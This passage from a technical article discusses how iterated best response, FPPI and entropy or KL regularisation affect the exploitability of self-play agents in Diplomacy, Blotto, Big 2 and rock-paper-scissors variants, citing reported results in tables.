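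SBR made the largest difference to IBR, which had made no progress with exact responses. Anthony and colleagues ran IBR with only two profiles and 16 candidates, the numbers they used in Diplomacy, for more than 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) in each of the three multiplayer games. To imitate a network that learns from examples, they built each new policy from samples of SBR's choices. IBR generally ended further from equilibrium than the same setup with opponents drawn from all past policies. But IBR did as well in two of the three games when half the candidates came from the initial policy and half from the latest one.

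The improvement looks larger than the rock-paper-scissors example would suggest, since there the noise only kept the policy from getting worse. This may be because Blotto has many reasonable allocations, so SBR's choices spread over a large part of the equilibrium mix. The measure is also less strict than NashConv because it counts coordinated choices in the players' favor.

Anthony and colleagues note that an equilibrium in Blotto covers a substantial share of the possible actions, whereas most sets of orders in Diplomacy are weak. A noisy choice therefore does little harm in Blotto but may do a lot in Diplomacy.

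Some evidence suggests that IBR did not cycle in Diplomacy either. Anthony and colleagues considered a game in which each of the seven players picks a saved checkpoint from one training run to play for them. The quantal response equilibrium of this game consistently put most of its probability on a recent checkpoint, for both IBR and FPPI-2. If the checkpoints had beaten each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium would have spread its probability over many of them.

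Progress was not perfectly smooth. The fourth checkpoint of the FPPI-2 run beat all the earlier ones, but every later checkpoint beat the fourth by more than it beat those earlier ones. The players in this game could also choose only from checkpoints of the same run, so a weakness shared by all the checkpoints would not have shown up.

### Training targets

The best Diplomacy evidence about noisy responses comes from the training targets, the policies that apply SBR on top of a network. If SBR found exact best responses, a target would be deterministic and therefore highly exploitable. Anthony and colleagues report the opposite. These are the best-found margins with four base profiles, from the 2020 conference version and from the preprint revised in 2022:

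| Method | Network, 2020 | Target, 2020 | Network, preprint | Target, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.325 | 0.193 | 0.341 | 0.187 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.275 | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.266 | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.271 |

The target had a lower margin than its network in 35 of the 36 comparisons across both versions, both exploiters and all numbers of profiles. The exception is FPPI-1 in the preprint, where the difference is well within the uncertainty. At four profiles, the drop in margin from network to target is large for IBR in both versions. In the 2020 figures, the drops for the other two methods are only slightly larger than the combined uncertainty.

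A target varies its orders because it draws new base profiles and candidates every turn. Suppose one set of orders is the best reply in some position, but each candidate has a 5% chance of being that set. With 16 candidates, the set appears at least once 56% of the time, so the target can play it at most 56% of the time. Otherwise, it plays the best of the candidates it drew. The base profiles add more variety, since a different guess about the opponents can change which candidate is best.

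This variety does not necessarily make the targets less exploitable. The tables are meant to show each network at its most exploitable temperature, but a target has no final temperature setting because it plays the candidate with the highest average value. The same network at t = 0.5 might therefore be less exploitable than the target. The graphs can't be used to check this because they show only the networks.

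The targets are also stronger players. When Anthony and colleagues gave IBR networks a larger version of the search, an ordinary IBR network scored 8.0% against six of them, compared with 13.6% against six networks without search. Better play of this kind probably explains some of the fall in the exploiters' margins.

Another possibility is that the exploiters were worse at attacking the targets. The value function is an unlikely cause, because each value network learned from games between training targets and should suit them at least as well as it suits the networks. The few base profiles are a more plausible one. If randomness mainly hides a target from an exploiter with a small sample, its advantage should shrink as the sample grows. The 2020 figures give these differences between the network's best-found margin and the target's:

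| Method | 1 profile | 2 profiles | 4 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.132 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.035 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.036 |

For FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, the advantage with four profiles is about half what it was with two, and it might disappear with eight or 16. For IBR the advantage persists, so the small sample is a less convincing explanation. Testing the targets with many more profiles would be a simple way to check this explanation, but it would be slow because drawing each profile requires a separate search for every opponent.

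SBR can also make a policy much worse. Anthony and colleagues added the larger search to the imitation network, using the value function it had learned from human games. A final FPPI-2 network, which had no access to its opponents' policies, scored 56.9% against six copies of the resulting policy, compared with 24.7% against six plain imitation networks. The researchers suspect that the value function caused this problem too. The search's random sampling of candidates and profiles could not make up for its choice of bad orders.

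### Mixing well and mixing at random

Work from 2026 also distinguishes variety that helps an agent learn from variety that protects it. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game in which each player starts with 13 hidden cards and tries to get rid of them first. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient method also used for the Street Fighter exploiters. Without an entropy bonus, the agent often played its top action with more than 90% probability, even in the opening play, where several choices were reasonable.

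Patwa then tried two sizes of bonus. These are the agents' win rates against three copies of each test opponent, where equal players would win 25%:

| Entropy bonus | Random player | Greedy player | Hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The moderate bonus did best against all three. Against the hand-written strategy, it gained 6.4 points over no bonus, which is unlikely to be due to luck in the games because each figure comes from 1,000 of them. But Patwa trained only one agent per setting, and another training run might rank the settings differently.

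None of these opponents adapts to the agent, so none can punish predictable play. A deterministic best response always exists against opponents with fixed policies. The bonus must therefore have helped in some other way, probably by making the agent try more actions during training and keeping it from settling too early on a poor one. Patwa suggests that random play also helps by making the agent less predictable. This is plausible for Big 2, but testing it would require an exploiter.

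Patwa also compared training against the current policy with training against a pool that included past checkpoints, which is closer to fictitious play. Training against the current policy gave a slightly higher win rate against the hand-written strategy, 43.5% compared with 40.6% for the pool. Training against old checkpoints may waste practice on mistakes the agent can already beat. It might still make the agent harder to exploit, but playing against these test opponents could not show that either.

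Rudolph and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured exploitability exactly. In more than 7,000 training runs on five two-player games, they compared ordinary policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus to methods built for games of hidden information. One of the latter, neural fictitious self-play, trains a network to represent the average of past responses, much as FPPI-1 does. It sometimes matched the policy-gradient methods but usually ended up more exploitable. They tested only its original version and stopped every run after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the result. Still, agents evidently don't need to average past policies to learn a mix of strategies that is fairly hard to exploit.

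An entropy bonus encourages bad actions as much as good ones. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative that pulls the agent towards a moving average of its past networks. After each update, the averaged network moves a small step towards the current one. As the agent learns to avoid an action, the averaged network gradually drops it too, but keeps the different good actions that the agent has favoured at different times.

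The researchers compared the two approaches in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. They then added a forfeit action that is worse than any ordinary loss. In a third version, players had to walk across a small grid to reach the square for rock, paper or scissors, and forfeited if they did not arrive in time. Most ways of moving on the grid lead to a forfeit. The average exploitability over 24 training runs was:

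| Version of the game | Entropy bonus, reduced during training | Moving average of past networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| With a forfeit action | 0.338 | 0.201 |
| With a grid to cross | 0.367 | 0.179 |

In the basic game, the entropy bonus and the moving average performed about equally well. Adding one bad action, forfeiting, made the entropy bonus perform clearly worse, while the moving average did at least as well as before. Maidment and colleagues explain that a strong bonus keeps the agent forfeiting, and once the bonus is weak enough for the agent to stop, it is too weak to make the agent mix the good actions.

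The figures in the last column are for the averaged network. The current network, which learns alongside it, had an exploitability of 0.314, 0.275 and 0.281 in the three versions, so part of the benefit comes from using the averaged network to play.

Diplomacy resembles the grid version more than the basic one because only a small share of a player's possible orders are good. A useful mix has to spread its probability over the few good sets of orders and leave out the rest. Neither a high softmax temperature nor a strong entropy bonus does this.

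### A bound on the damage from further training

More self-play training can turn a nearly sound mix of strategies into a completely exploitable policy, because the agent keeps improving against its own current policy. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors almost perfectly but chooses paper slightly too often. The best reply to that bias is to play scissors every time, which loses every game to rock.

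Kubicek and colleagues show that a penalty for moving away from the original policy limits this damage. Call the original policy the magnet, and let ε be the two players' combined possible gain against it. The agent trains with a penalty of weight η on its KL divergence from the magnet, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The combined gain against the new policies is then at most

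ε + R × √(4ε/η)

where R is the largest reward or loss in the game. If the magnet is an exact equilibrium, ε is 0 and the policy stays unexploitable for any positive η. If the magnet is flawed, a larger η keeps the agent closer to it.

The bound can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.2, it allows a combined gain of 0.65, more than 30 times that of the original policy. Keeping the increase below 0.05 would require an η of at least 32. In rock-paper-scissors experiments, Kubicek and colleagues started from policies with an exploitability below 0.02. The agent stayed fairly close to equilibrium when the magnet was fixed, but drifted towards the exploitable best response when the magnet moved with it. It also drifted further when the penalty was weaker.

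This result differs from the one for entropy bonuses, where a smaller weight gives a tighter limit on exploitability, because the two penalties pull the agent towards different policies. An entropy bonus pulls it towards uniform play, which is a poor policy in most games, so a strong pull is harmful. A strong pull towards a nearly sound policy preserves whatever good mixing that policy already has. This difference also explains why the moving magnet can help in *EMAgnet*, where the agent is still learning a policy for the whole game, and do harm here, where the agent trains against an assumed opponent who cannot respond.

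The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game, a fixed magnet and an exact solution of the game with the penalty. It also measures distance between complete plans for the game, whereas a neural network gives separate probabilities at each decision. If the agent retrains for only part of a game, the limit applies only within that part, and exploitability over the whole game can rise beyond it.

Diplomacy meets none of these conditions, but Anthony and colleagues trained their agents with something similar to a magnet. They describe the source of SBR's candidates as a regulariser on the next policy, and the candidates from the imitation network pulled the agents towards human play. But nothing guaranteed that the resulting mix was hard to exploit.
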